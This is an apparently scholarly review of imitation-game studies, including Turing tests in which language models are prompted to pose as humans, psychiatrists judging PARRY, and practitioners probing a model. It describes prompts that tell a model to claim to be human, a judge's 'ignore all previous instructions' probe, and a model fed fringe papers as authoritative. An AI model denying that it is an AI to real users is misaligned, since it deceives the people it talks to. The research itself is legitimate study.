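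Nobody has shown that this made the therapists any better at understanding patients. The researchers did not measure their understanding before and after the session or follow up the therapists' patients. We also don't know how long the therapists remembered the experience.

Testing the idea would take two groups of therapists. One would play the game and discuss it with patients, while the other spent the same afternoon in an ordinary discussion with patients. Some months later, both would answer questions written by patients they had never met. Without the second group, the organiser could not tell whether the game had helped more than an afternoon of frank conversation would have. The questions would also have to be new, because therapists who had memorised what to say about mirrors would do well on the old ones.

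The street-crossing study has a more practical format for scoring individual members of a profession. Arsal and colleagues wanted to use it to assess the professional development of mobility specialists, who did not have to pose as blind. The 32 judgements from each specialist give much more information than one game per therapist, but still not much for assessing one person. A specialist who judged 70% of them correctly might have a long-run rate between about 54% and 86%, so a manager could pick out the very weak and the very strong but should not rank the people in between.

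## Language models judged by ordinary members of a culture

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can be the pretender without any change to the basic game. The target group is then all human beings, or a smaller group such as Finns.

A human pretender relies on whatever they have picked up about the target group, while a model needs a prompt, written instructions that it receives before the conversation starts. The same model can do well with one prompt and badly with another, so a score applies to the model and prompt together.

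To spot a fake nurse, a judge needs to know what nurses know. A judge looking for a machine also relies on ideas about what machines can't do, and those ideas may be out of date.

### The San Diego games

Jones and Bergen gave each judge a single partner in their earlier experiment with GPT-4, but in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) they let judges talk to a person and a program side by side.

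The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as non-pretender. The judge had five minutes to chat with the non-pretender and the program on a split screen, then chose which one was human and gave a confidence level and a reason. There were 1,023 games, and a typical conversation had eight messages. The software delayed the program's replies according to their length, so that speed would not give it away.

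OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with two prompts. In the shorter one, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it the rules, recent news and facts that the human players would share, such as the current psychology courses. In the persona prompt, they also asked the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played only with the short prompt. They included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, to check that judges could catch a weak pretender.

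The table gives the win rates, with combined figures calculated from the published counts. Jones and Bergen sometimes call the win rate the "pass rate", but it is different from the Cardiff pass rate.

| Pretender | Games | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Combined win rate | IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 254 | 69% | 76% | 73% | −0.46 |
| LLaMa, persona | 247 | 45% | 65% | 56% | −0.13 |
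| LLaMa, no persona | 123 | 26% | 47% | 38% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 141 | 28% | 42% | 35% | 0.29 |
| ELIZA | 133 | 18% | 27% | 23% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 125 | 17% | 25% | 22% | 0.57 |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of players.

LLaMa's combined 56% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it averages two different results. Students picked LLaMa over the real person slightly less than half the time, while Prolific players did so almost two times in three, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on common ground, such as campus lunch spots and current slang. But the students did better with almost every kind of question, so shared local knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

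GPT-4.5 with the persona had an identification ratio so far below 0 that it would fail a test of equivalence. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also differ in how human they seem, so a machine can seem more human than most people, much as it can write better poetry than they do. They add that the human players might have done as well if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This is plausible, and a control group of such players would have tested it.

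To see whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of fifteen minutes each, with 205 Prolific players. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. LLaMa had won 65% among Prolific players in the shorter games. Luck alone would produce a change that large about one time in nine, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little, but they still picked the human less than half the time against GPT-5 and LLaMa.

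### The Christchurch games

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, first published in 2025. To follow Turing's 1950 text as closely as possible, they ran both the machine game and the man-and-woman game and compared how often judges were wrong in each.

The researchers recruited people at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand. After exclusions, 37 games of each kind remained, with 185 players who each took one role in one game. The judge sat alone in a room with a laptop for each respondent, practised on a dummy chatbot, and took as long as they liked. To give a verdict, the judge stuck notes marked "COMPUTER" and "HUMAN" on the laptops. Because Turing had wanted judges who were not experts on machines, the researchers kept people from computer science and philosophy out of the machine games.

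Judges correctly identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games and the man in only 16 of 37. (One sentence in the paper's results attaches these two figures to the wrong games.) The identification ratios are 0.95 for the machine and −0.14 for the man. By Turing's standard, the machine should have misled judges about as often as the man did, but it misled them once and the man misled them 21 times.

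The judges in the second game were 19 men and 18 women. Temtsin and colleagues note that the men posing as women fooled them at a rate not significantly different from 50%, so Turing's standard was no easier to meet than one set at chance. They still recommend playing both games because Turing did.

Wellyanto and colleagues compared human and machine pretenders more directly. They tested their model against the researcher it imitated, and also ran ten rounds in which the model and one of the researcher's friends both posed as that researcher. Judges took the model for the researcher in seven of them. Ten rounds are far too few to show that the model was a better imitator than the friends, but this design needs only one set of games, while Turing's needs two.

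### Why the results differ

The two teams made different choices on almost everything that an organiser has to decide.

| | San Diego | Christchurch |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B, GPT-5 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Prompt | A young introvert who uses slang, or no persona | A student at the university who answers formally in up to two sentences |
| Time | 5 minutes, or exactly 15 | No limit; 14 minutes on average |
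| Players | Several games each, in both roles | One game and one role each, in person, with practice |
| Benchmark | 50% | A man posing as a woman |

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier positive results. Their data give this little support, because judges were no more often correct in longer games, and they were correct in all four machine games that ended within five minutes. But this comparison is weak evidence either way, since judges stop when they feel sure, so the short games were probably the easy ones. The fifteen-minute games in San Diego are better evidence against the explanation, because they lasted about as long as the average machine game in Christchurch and judges still could not pick out the person.

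The prompt is a more likely cause. The Christchurch researchers told the model to use formal language but also to make frequent grammatical errors. They also told it to wait before answering, as a person would, but a program that only produces text cannot do that, so the answers may have arrived suspiciously fast unless the researchers' software added the pause. The San Diego researchers used a persona built for informal chat, which they had picked because it had worked.

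The models also differed. The closest San Diego match to GPT-4-Turbo was GPT-4o without a persona, which judges caught 78% of the time. Chance does not easily explain the gap between that and the 97% in Christchurch, so the room, the practice or the single role may also have helped the judges.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* criticises the San Diego games for giving players the instructions for both roles together, not quizzing them on the instructions, and offering no bonus for a right answer. For the paper, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria ran their own comparison on a paid-work website. In the simple version, judges chatted for two minutes with one partner, which was always a machine. In the stricter version, judges had five minutes with a person and a machine together. They saw only the instructions for their own role, had to pass a quiz, and shared a bonus with the human respondent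 if they were right. The same model passed the simple version but failed the stricter one.

Their result shows that the set-up can decide the outcome, but they changed the bonus, the quiz, the time and the human comparison all at once, so nobody can tell which made the difference. Organisers should probably offer a bonus, because it is cheap and a judge who doesn't care is easy to fool.

In Christchurch, GPT-4-Turbo failed with one particular prompt. Temtsin and colleagues think this failure may extend to other models because progress has become incremental, but the results for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are strong evidence against this.

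### How much credit the prompt deserves

Temtsin and colleagues also object to personas as such. Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that some said had passed the Turing test in 2014, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges may have excused its odd English. They see a similar problem in the persona that Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4 in the earlier two-player study, which was young, cheeky, bad at mathematics and not very knowledgeable.

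Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions of some kind. A person wrote ELIZA's script too, and a model without a prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. They also argue that superficial tricks can't be enough in a three-player game, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in about half of its games.

This last argument works only if judges assess more than surface features. In San Diego, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style, such as a typing error or a "human" turn of phrase. If judges decide on style, a model can win by being prompted to use the right style.

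A persona can excuse a model's ignorance. A model told to play a student nurse in her first week could answer half the judge's questions with "not sure, I've only just started", and the judge would have to accept it. The persona should have as much experience as the non-pretender, and the organiser should publish the full prompt.

If a researcher has spent weeks writing a prompt to find a persona that works, part of the pretender's skill is the researcher's. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

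To avoid writing the prompt themselves, Segersven and Henttonen asked a language model to suggest one that would make a language model a credible imitator. They first told it that they were organising a Turing test, in which people would try to distinguish one another from a language model, as part of a study of language and culture at two Finnish universities.

The prompt it produced described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35, chatting casually and used to typing fast on a phone. The aim was to seem ordinary, without trying to be clever or helpful. The prompt allowed incomplete sentences, small hesitations, mild sarcasm, forgotten details and evasive answers. It ruled out lists, textbook structure, balanced arguments, constant friendly agreement and understanding everything too quickly. The model was to say it was human if asked whether it was an AI.

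The prompt the model wrote for itself looks very like what a researcher would have written, and it covers most of the habits that give a chatbot away. This counts against Bergen's doubt, at least for newer models. But the model may have learned how to write it from people, since researchers had been publishing such prompts for several years. The Finnish study also had no games with a plain prompt, so we can't tell how much the self-written one helped. A second request would have produced a somewhat different prompt, so an organiser could ask for ten, use them all, and see whether the score depends on which one the model received.

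### Thirty-six games in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen expected judges in Finland to identify the machine, and registered this prediction before collecting data. They had several reasons. Models are trained on much less Finnish than English. Everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language, and less of it is publicly available as text. Finns use AI more than most Europeans, so they should know what its writing looks like. And in earlier imitation games, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

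They ran the games in May 2026 on a website that anyone can now use, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the pretender. They recruited players from a participant database at Tampere University and raffled four gift cards among them. Of the 66 people who registered, 36 finished. Those who registered were mostly women, their average age was 37, and 55 of them used language models at least monthly.

Each player was a judge in one game and the non-pretender in another, and switched between the two on the same screen. The judge's question went to another player and to the model, and both answers appeared together. The judge recorded a verdict after each pair of answers, as in the Cardiff games. Judges could ask anything and had no time limit, but they had to ask at least three questions before giving a final verdict. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, far longer than those in San Diego.

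The prediction failed. The final identification ratio was 0.03, though 36 games leave it very uncertain.

Relying on language misled these judges (a sequential ratio of −0.35), and they did better when they relied on signs of a personal life or the supposed limits of machines. Excluding all the turns they decided on language raises the ratio to 0.13, which is only slightly better than guessing. The advantage of the two better grounds is uncertain, with p-values of 0.043 and 0.059.

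The judges' clearest mistake was relying on colloquial Finnish. Across 23 turns, 16 judges said they had chosen a respondent because the answer was in everyday spoken language. Two of those judgements were right, six were undecided and fifteen were wrong. If all 23 were among the turns that Segersven and Henttonen classed as linguistic, they account for about two thirds of the amount by which wrong guesses outnumbered right ones in that group.

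In the paper's example exchange, the judge asked what tips the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One said not to stress so much about what others think, that not everything works out straight away, and to do the things you like even if they're a bit embarrassing. The other said to start exercising earlier, that there was no hurry to decide what to be, and to put money into Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge chose the first answer as the human one because it lacked a comma and used "mee", a spoken form of the Finnish verb for "go". The judge did not mention the Bitcoin joke, which made the second answer the more specific of the two.

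The model's prompt asked for everyday expressions and imperfect sentences, so the judges were relying on features the model had been told to produce. The human players had no such instruction. Some of them probably wrote careful, correct Finnish because they were taking part in a university study, which made them look like machines. The persona may also have sounded younger than many of the real players, who were 19 to 65 years old.

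Segersven and Henttonen point out that in games between people, judges have consistently been most accurate when they based their verdicts on language. A person who moved to Finland as an adult may know its politics and television and still get the slang slightly wrong. Human pretenders usually know more about a group than they can express in its way of talking. The group's way of talking seems to have been the easy part for the model, so a judge with experience only of human impostors would rely too much on language.

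The games tested whether a respondent seemed to be a person who writes Finnish more than whether it seemed to be a Finn. The judges knew that one respondent was a machine, and they looked for slang and for signs of a self or of software. None of the five kinds of reason concerned knowledge of Finnish life as such. A human comparison would have helped here too, because if Swedes who had learned Finnish had also played, the organiser would know whether these judges could detect a cultural outsider at all.

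### Matching the length of answers

Segersven and Henttonen added one instruction to the prompt the model had written, telling it to make each answer about as long as the human's. They describe this as matching word counts, but the prompt specifies characters. In the exchange about the ten-year-old self, the two Finnish answers are 30 and 29 words long.

Length is worth controlling because a judge who identifies the model because it writes too much, as chatbots often do, has learned little about its grasp of Finnish life. *A moral Turing test* asked people whether a person or a model had written a justification for a moral choice, and found that length and typing errors both influenced their guesses.

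Matching the length of the model's answers to the human's gives the model information that no human pretender gets, because how much people write is part of how they answer. If a real Finn answers a question about small talk on the bus in four words, that brevity is itself fairly Finnish, and the model is told to be equally brief before it writes anything. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that the match may have helped the model, and suggest comparing games with and without it. Giving both respondents the same fixed length range, as in games between people, would avoid the problem.

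### What judges believe about machines

Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the result of an imitation game depends on the judges' AI literacy, meaning realistic expectations of what current systems can and can't do. They inferred this from the reasons judges gave. They could not check whether players who used chatbots more did better, because they had not linked the questionnaire to the games.

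Results from other studies are mixed on whether such a link exists. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, people who knew more about language models, and people who had played more games, were better at detecting AI. In the later San Diego games, neither knowledge of language models nor how often people used chatbots had a consistent effect.

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put 786 people into small text-based teams to solve problems, without telling them that some teammates were machines. Afterwards they classified each teammate as human, AI, or impossible to tell. Their sensitivity was 0.12, where 0 is guessing, and scores on a test of AI literacy did not predict who did better. The participants had not been questioning anybody, so the study is weaker evidence about judges in a game, who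 are suspicious from the start.

These findings are compatible if general knowledge of AI matters less than being right about a few specific signs. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) looked at which signs people use. More than 3,800 people each read one short story about people misleading or misunderstanding one another, and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a model. Half the comparisons used GPT-4 and half GPT-5. The models had not been told to imitate people.

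GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges made good use of this difference. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, but judges still relied on length. They gave little weight to the denser punctuation and fewer typing errors that now distinguished GPT-5's answers. When judges had to identify the human answer, their sensitivity fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. The answers still differed enough for a simple statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors to separate GPT-5's from people's 93% of the time.

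People who often used chatbots did better against GPT-5, but only when the instruction was to find the AI's answer. Judges as a whole also did better with that instruction, with a sensitivity of 0.77. Finding the AI's answer is logically the same task as finding the human's, because picking one identifies the other, but the wording still affected performance. An organiser should therefore use the same wording in every game and not compare scores from games with different instructions.

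Judges' false beliefs about AI can also help a very weak pretender. Some of the San Diego judges who chose ELIZA, a 1960s program, as the human said that it was sarcastic, or that an AI would not be so rude. They were comparing it with the polite assistants they knew.

Judges can learn, at least in simple settings. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes middle-school pupils who played a game with AI players modelled on them. At first some voted out classmates for spelling and punctuating correctly. Later they noticed the system's limits. It talked only about things they had told it, and one pupil noticed that it never accused anyone. Similarly, the most accurate judges in San Diego tested the system's limits by typing nonsense or telling the respondent to ignore all previous instructions, a common way of getting a chatbot to drop its role. Asking about the weather or human experiences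 was among the least effective approaches, probably because models' training data includes so much about both.

Judges who type nonsense may catch the machine, but that doesn't test whether it can talk like a Finn. To study cultural fluency, an organiser should ban such tricks and show the judges a few samples of the model's writing beforehand, including slang, so that they don't rely on outdated signs. To learn whether ordinary people would be fooled online, the organiser should give the judges no such rules or samples. Running half the games each way would show how much of the score comes from the judges' beliefs about machines.

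### Which models the results cover

Published tests lag well behind the models. The conversation task in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) is one of the largest, with 7,717 tests, but its newest system is a version of GPT-3.5. The three-player games described here included models as recent as GPT-5 in San Diego and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finland, the latter being the most advanced model available on the University of Helsinki's service at the time.

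No published imitation game appears to have tested the strongest models of late 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of one such model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, but that is little evidence of whether the model can pass as an ordinary member of a culture. With a good persona, newer models would probably do at least as well as GPT-5. Their performance with a plain prompt is harder to predict, because GPT-4.5 barely beat ELIZA without a persona, despite being a far better model in every other respect.

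*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, could tell if a person or an AI had written a text. Zhao and colleagues also used models as judges, and GPT-5 had a sensitivity of about 2.0 on the pairs where people managed 0.27. An organiser could run a model over the finished dialogues as a check. If the model finds the pretender easily and the human judges can't, the answers do differ, and the judges failed partly because they didn't notice the differences. The model doesn't belong to the target group, though, and may be relying on punctuation that no Finn would care about.

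A good result can be hard to repeat. Jones and Bergen could not use their most successful pretender in their fifteen-minute games because OpenAI had withdrawn it. An organiser should record the exact version of the model, the settings, the full prompt and the dates of the games, and keep every transcript so that later judges can at least read the same answers.

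## Language models judged by practitioners

The judges in San Diego and Finland were trying to identify a person with whom they shared little beyond being human or being Finnish. Practitioners can ask more revealing questions. A climber can ask about fear on a rock face, or a programmer about a bug that won't go away, and most outsiders would soon struggle to answer. If a language model passes as a practitioner with such judges, it has the kind of fluency that Collins thinks people get only by spending years among practitioners.

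### From PARRY to the Feigenbaum test

Specialists were trying to tell a machine from a person fifty years before there were capable chatbots. In 1971 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University described PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient in an interview. PARRY kept three numbers, which stood for anger, fear and mistrust, and checked each message for wording that its designers had classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. "You belong in a hospital" counted as malevolent and raised the number for anger. The program then picked a ready-made reply to suit the message, the topic and the three numbers. When anger was high, the reply might be "Do you know what you are doing?"

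Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, asked whether experts could tell the program PARRY from a paranoid patient. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a patient and PARRY by teletype, without knowing that either was a program. The researchers then sent 100 other psychiatrists a pair of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, told them that one interviewee was a computer, and asked which one it was. They put the same question to 100 members of a computing society, since people who know computers might be better at spotting one.

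Colby reported a further round in a draft book chapter, *Validation* (1974), for which he made a version of PARRY that chose at random from the same stock of replies, whatever the interviewer had typed. The table gives the verdicts of everyone who replied.

| Judges | Program | Right | Wrong | IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY | 21 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Computer scientists | PARRY | 32 | 35 | −0.04 |
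| Psychiatrists | Random version | 34 | 35 | −0.01 |

All three groups did no better than guessing. The random version's replies had nothing to do with the questions, which made it about as poor a pretender as anyone could devise, so Colby concluded that the test was weak. Collecting even ten times as many verdicts would not have strengthened it, because all 69 verdicts on the random version rested on interviews by two psychiatrists.

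The test had clear flaws. The interviewers did not know there was anything to detect, so they asked what a psychiatrist asks at a first meeting. The judges who did know could only read the transcripts, not ask questions. The paranoid role also made almost any reply plausible. In one of the printed transcripts, the doctor asks why people stare at the patient, and the program replies "What about my looks?" A psychiatrist can put that down to paranoia, much as judges may have excused Eugene Goostman's poor English.

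Colby sent transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists and asked for ratings on twelve scales. PARRY scored higher than the patients for failing to understand language, for disordered thought and for bizarreness, and lower for delusions. The judges could see that the two interviewees differed, but they couldn't tell which differences pointed to a machine, since a real patient may also be bizarre. Colby recommended such ratings over simply asking which interviewee is the machine, because they show what to repair. An organiser can also use them to check whether judges found any difference at all.

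Colby and Hilf expected PARRY to fail if expert judges did the interviewing themselves. In a later test, ten psychiatrists each interviewed a patient and the program, and five identified the program correctly. Ten verdicts are too few to settle whether that expectation was right, because five correct out of ten is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

PARRY simulated a patient, so even the psychiatrists who interviewed it were not judging whether it was a fellow psychiatrist. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum addressed this in 2003 by proposing a test in which a program stands in for an expert in a field such as chemistry. Another expert in the field questions the program and a human expert as colleagues, asking them to solve problems and explain results. The test is close to the game that Collins played with gravitational-wave physicists, except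 that the judges there could not ask for mathematics, a restriction that protected Collins but that a current language model hardly needs.

### An imitation Dennett

The philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett wrote a great deal, which made him convenient to imitate. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues further trained GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, on Dennett's works. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best. Judges then saw all five answers to a question and had to find Dennett's. A judge who guessed would be right 20% of the time.

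The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51% of the time. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues had predicted 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. Another 302 judges, all readers of philosophy blogs, did about as well as the experts. The last 98 were ordinary research participants, who were asked to find the answer of an "actual human philosopher" and scored close to chance.

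The experts were right 51% of the time, well above the 20% that guessing among five answers would give, but far below what the researchers expected. On the usual assumptions, 51% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05. Judges with that sensitivity would be right about 77% of the time when choosing between one real answer and one imitation, which gives an identification ratio of about 0.54 and a pass rate of 46%.

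Oddly, the experts did no better than the blog readers. Perhaps many of the blog readers also knew Dennett's work well, or perhaps both groups relied on something any experienced reader of philosophy would notice, such as an argument that goes nowhere, and the experts' knowledge of Dennett added little. The percentages don't show which explanation is right.

This was closer to a quiz than an imitation game, because the judges had not written the questions and could not follow up an answer they doubted. The subject also suited a machine, because a philosopher's opinions are mostly in his books. If reading is ever enough to produce a good imitation, it should be enough here, so success here would be little evidence of success in trades whose knowledge people seldom write down. GPT-3 is also several generations old, and the 51% result does not show how well Dennett's readers would do against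 a current model.

### Rock climbers

Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, report a pilot study that used an imitation game in the Cardiff sense. Rock climbers were the judges and non-pretenders, and ChatGPT-4, prompted to answer as a climber, was the pretender. The judges could ask anything they thought would distinguish a machine from a fellow climber.

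The model passed as a climber in several areas of climbers' talk but fell short in one, experience, particularly the experience of having a body. Segersven and Mannila's *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game* adds that, in the same study, the model was convincing in its climbing jargon and factual knowledge but unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

Anyone can read that climbers are afraid of falling, but climbers learn from each other what an ordinary bout of fear is like and how people admit to it or hide it. In an invented example, not one from the study, a judge asks when the respondent last backed off a route. A pretender who has only read about climbing may give sound reasons, such as bad weather or poor rock. A climber might write that she had done harder moves the week before but couldn't let go of the last good hold, and that she told her partner it was the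 cold. Similarly, a pretender can learn from books what to train but may not know how climbers talk about the sessions they skipped.

The language model's failure fits both Dreyfus's account and Collins's. Dreyfus held that full understanding requires a body, and a language model has never climbed. On Collins's account, someone who had spent years among climbers without leaving the ground could learn to talk about fear as climbers do, much as the blind players learned to talk about tennis balls they had never seen. But a language model hasn't spent time with climbers either.

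A second kind of pretender would help to show whether the model lacks time among climbers or the physical experience of climbing. The organiser could recruit people who have driven a climbing partner to the crag for ten years, listened to the talk in the car and the pub, and never put on a harness. If they talk convincingly about fear where the model does not, the model probably lacked time among climbers. If they fail in the same way, physical experience looks more important. It would also matter if models began to succeed, as they may already have done. In the Finnish games, signs of physical presence did not help judges to catch the newer ChatGPT 5.2. Judges rarely relied on such signs, and the games were not about climbing, but the weakness that climbers found in ChatGPT-4 may belong to that model more than to machines in general.

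Another, more mundane explanation is that companies train their assistants to be helpful and even-tempered, and an assistant with those habits may turn a question about fear into advice about managing it. If so, the remedy is a better prompt. Segersven and Arminen conclude that a model's language skills come from what they call human-AI ensembles, so whoever wrote the prompt is partly responsible for the failure.

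### A programmer who is stuck

Segersven and Mannila have since turned the climbing study into a general format, the Competence Imitation Game, for any group that shares a competence. They intend it mainly for teaching, with players discussing the results afterwards. Working programmers at the University of Helsinki have tried a prototype, and Segersven and Mannila print one exchange from a game with professional programmers.

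The judge asked the respondents what they do when they are stuck on a programming task. One said they start by understanding the problem, then check the error messages, break the problem into parts, look for help in the documentation or online, and if necessary ask colleagues or "the community". The other said that it depends on the problem, but that they look for information first, for example in existing code, and if really stuck ask a colleague who seems likely to know about the topic.

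The judge correctly chose the person who said that it depends, and gave two reasons. The judge found a straightforward answer suspicious because problems come in many kinds, and thought the commas in the first answer made it read like a list, which suggested an AI. Only the first reason has to do with programming. The second concerns how chatbots write, and a prompt that forbids lists, like the one in the Finnish games, would have removed that clue.

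The judge did not mention that the model's programmer asks colleagues in general, while the real programmer asks a particular colleague. Knowing whom to ask is what Collins missed most when he drifted away from the physicists. The follow-up "How do you decide whom to ask?" might have been a better question than the one about being stuck.

Segersven and Mannila do not report how often the programmers were right. They print the exchange to show what a judge can draw on, and it is not evidence for anything more.

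### The physicists' reasons for ignoring a paper

Collins and Thorne ask how physicists know which papers to ignore, and whether a language model could acquire that knowledge. Their study compares two ways of learning. It does not use an imitation game or ask physicists to detect a model.

The physicists' half comes from a study that Collins published in 2014. He sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university professor of physics, which argued that detectors with their light paths in a vacuum, the standard design, could not detect the waves. One recipient found it professionally done, with clear figures and equations that were mostly explained. The recipients nevertheless recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further. Collins combined their explanations with his own knowledge of the field into a list of eight reasons:

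- training directs physicists' attention to some things and away from others;
- something about the style was wrong;
- they had never heard of the journal;
- they had never heard of the author;
- they had never come across this article, or a similar one by the same author;
- the author had little record of scientific accomplishment;
- the paper and the journal drew on a closed circle of authors who cited one another;
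- it was a typical anti-relativity paper, of a kind whose day had passed.

Collins and Thorne argue that these judgements are almost entirely tacit, and that physicists learn them by talking in small groups that no language model has access to. But they did not show the fringe paper to any model. They asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them said no. They also tried variations on a well-known game-show puzzle. Their claim about fringe papers therefore rests on an argument about where models get their information. That argument might be right, and a trial could test it fairly easily.

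The list gives some reason for doubt. Authors' publication records and who cites whom are public, so a model with a search tool could check both, and could find out whether a journal is obscure. Collins and Thorne allow that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources alone. They answer that physicists would not accept a statistical measure in place of their own sense of what is relevant, because it would rule out every new idea from the start. Two of the physicists had mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein or a grand insight. Physicists also consider a strange idea if its author has earned their respect, as they did when the physicist Joe Weber claimed that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed.

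This is a good argument against letting a model decide which papers physicists read, but a weaker argument that a model would fail an imitation game, where it only has to answer as a physicist would. The reasons were tacit until Collins collected them and are now in print, so a model that has read his list can repeat them, including the remark about Einstein.

Collins and Thorne reply that knowledge constantly moves from talk into text, while new tacit knowledge keeps forming. Their example is the TEA laser, a gas laser that many laboratories tried to build. In a working laser, a heavy capacitor hung upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. People who worked from the circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed because this made the connecting lead too long. People who had spent time among successful builders could copy the arrangement without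 knowing why it mattered, and the explanation was widely understood and written down only later. If this is typical, judges who want to catch a model should ask about current practices that nobody has yet explained in writing.

### Questions that only an insider would get right

In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), two physics professors wrote questions for language models about gravitational waves and the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. They marked ChatGPT 5.1's answers out of ten for correctness, and most of the marks were between 7 and 9.

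They then gave the same model ten papers on each subject from viXra, an online archive of alternative physics, and told it to treat them as authoritative. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject. The answers were as fluent as before, but the physicists scored them at or near zero. Collins and colleagues see no reason to think that a layperson would notice the change, though they did not ask any laypeople.

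These marks are weak evidence of whether the model sounds like a physicist. Some of the questions were very easy ("Do gravitational waves exist?"), and an answer can be correct without being one a specialist would write. The physicists did not mark their colleagues' answers alongside the model's, so there is no benchmark like the specialists' own total in Collins's 2015 test. The viXra version could still be useful in an imitation game as a weak pretender. Because it writes well but has learned the wrong things, it could be used to check that judges attend to the physics and not the prose.

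Two harder questions from Collins went to a panel of models. One was whether an interferometer could detect a gravitational wave that expands and contracts space equally in all directions. The answers were mostly bland. Some included bizarre suggestions that anyone who had worked with the detectors would have known were impossible, because nobody can turn a detector with arms several kilometres long, or know beforehand when a wave will arrive and from where.

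The other prompt contained deliberate errors in the physics. The task was to write up, for a physics journal, LIGO's detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. A neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models pointed this out. None pointed out that a black hole of 1,000 solar masses produces a signal at too low a frequency for LIGO to detect.

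The trap is a little unfair because the models were asked to write up the finding, not to say whether they believed it, and they did what was asked. Collins and colleagues do not report how physicists responded to the same request. In an imitation game, the organiser would present the item differently, perhaps as a message from a colleague asking what the respondent thinks, and would prompt the model to react as a specialist. Newer models may also do better than those on the panel.

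A question that sounds routine except for one impossible detail, which a specialist would notice at once, is still a very good type of question. Such questions exploit what Collins and Thorne call "overshadowing". When people have written a great deal about a standard case, a model may give the standard answer even though a small change in the question has made that answer nonsense. Unlike typing gibberish, this kind of question also tests the respondent's grasp of the trade, and it would catch the textbook reader as well. For nurses, the detail might be a drug that nobody would give by the stated route.

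### Whether fluency needs company

The published tests cast some doubt on Collins's claim that nobody can socialise a computer. Models have passed as ordinary people in two languages, and ChatGPT-4 could handle climbers' slang without in-person contact with climbers.

Text may carry more of a community's knowledge than Collins allowed. He was thinking of a person in a library, who can read a few thousand papers at most. A language model learns from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and much of it is not papers. Climbers and programmers argue, boast and complain online, so a model can learn from a good deal of what they once said only to one another. Collins and Thorne treat email and text messages as a continuation of conversation, but only between people who first got to know each other face to face. They also count the success of neural networks as a triumph for the sociology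 of knowledge, because networks come closer than earlier kinds of AI to being embedded in human societies.

On this view, Collins was right that knowledge belongs to groups but wrong about how an individual or a machine has to acquire it. Segersven and Henttonen similarly think that those who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence it takes to keep up a fluent conversation. But a student nurse who hopes to sound like a ward nurse cannot read a billion messages, so for people, years of talking with practitioners may remain the only practical way.

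The other possibility is that the tests were too easy. The PARRY experiments are the clearest case, since a program that ignored the questions did as well as one that answered them. The judges of the imitation Dennett could not ask questions, while the climbers could, and they found a weakness. But easy tests do not explain why the Finnish judges, who wrote their own questions, still performed at chance. A defender of Collins has to blame their trust in slang.

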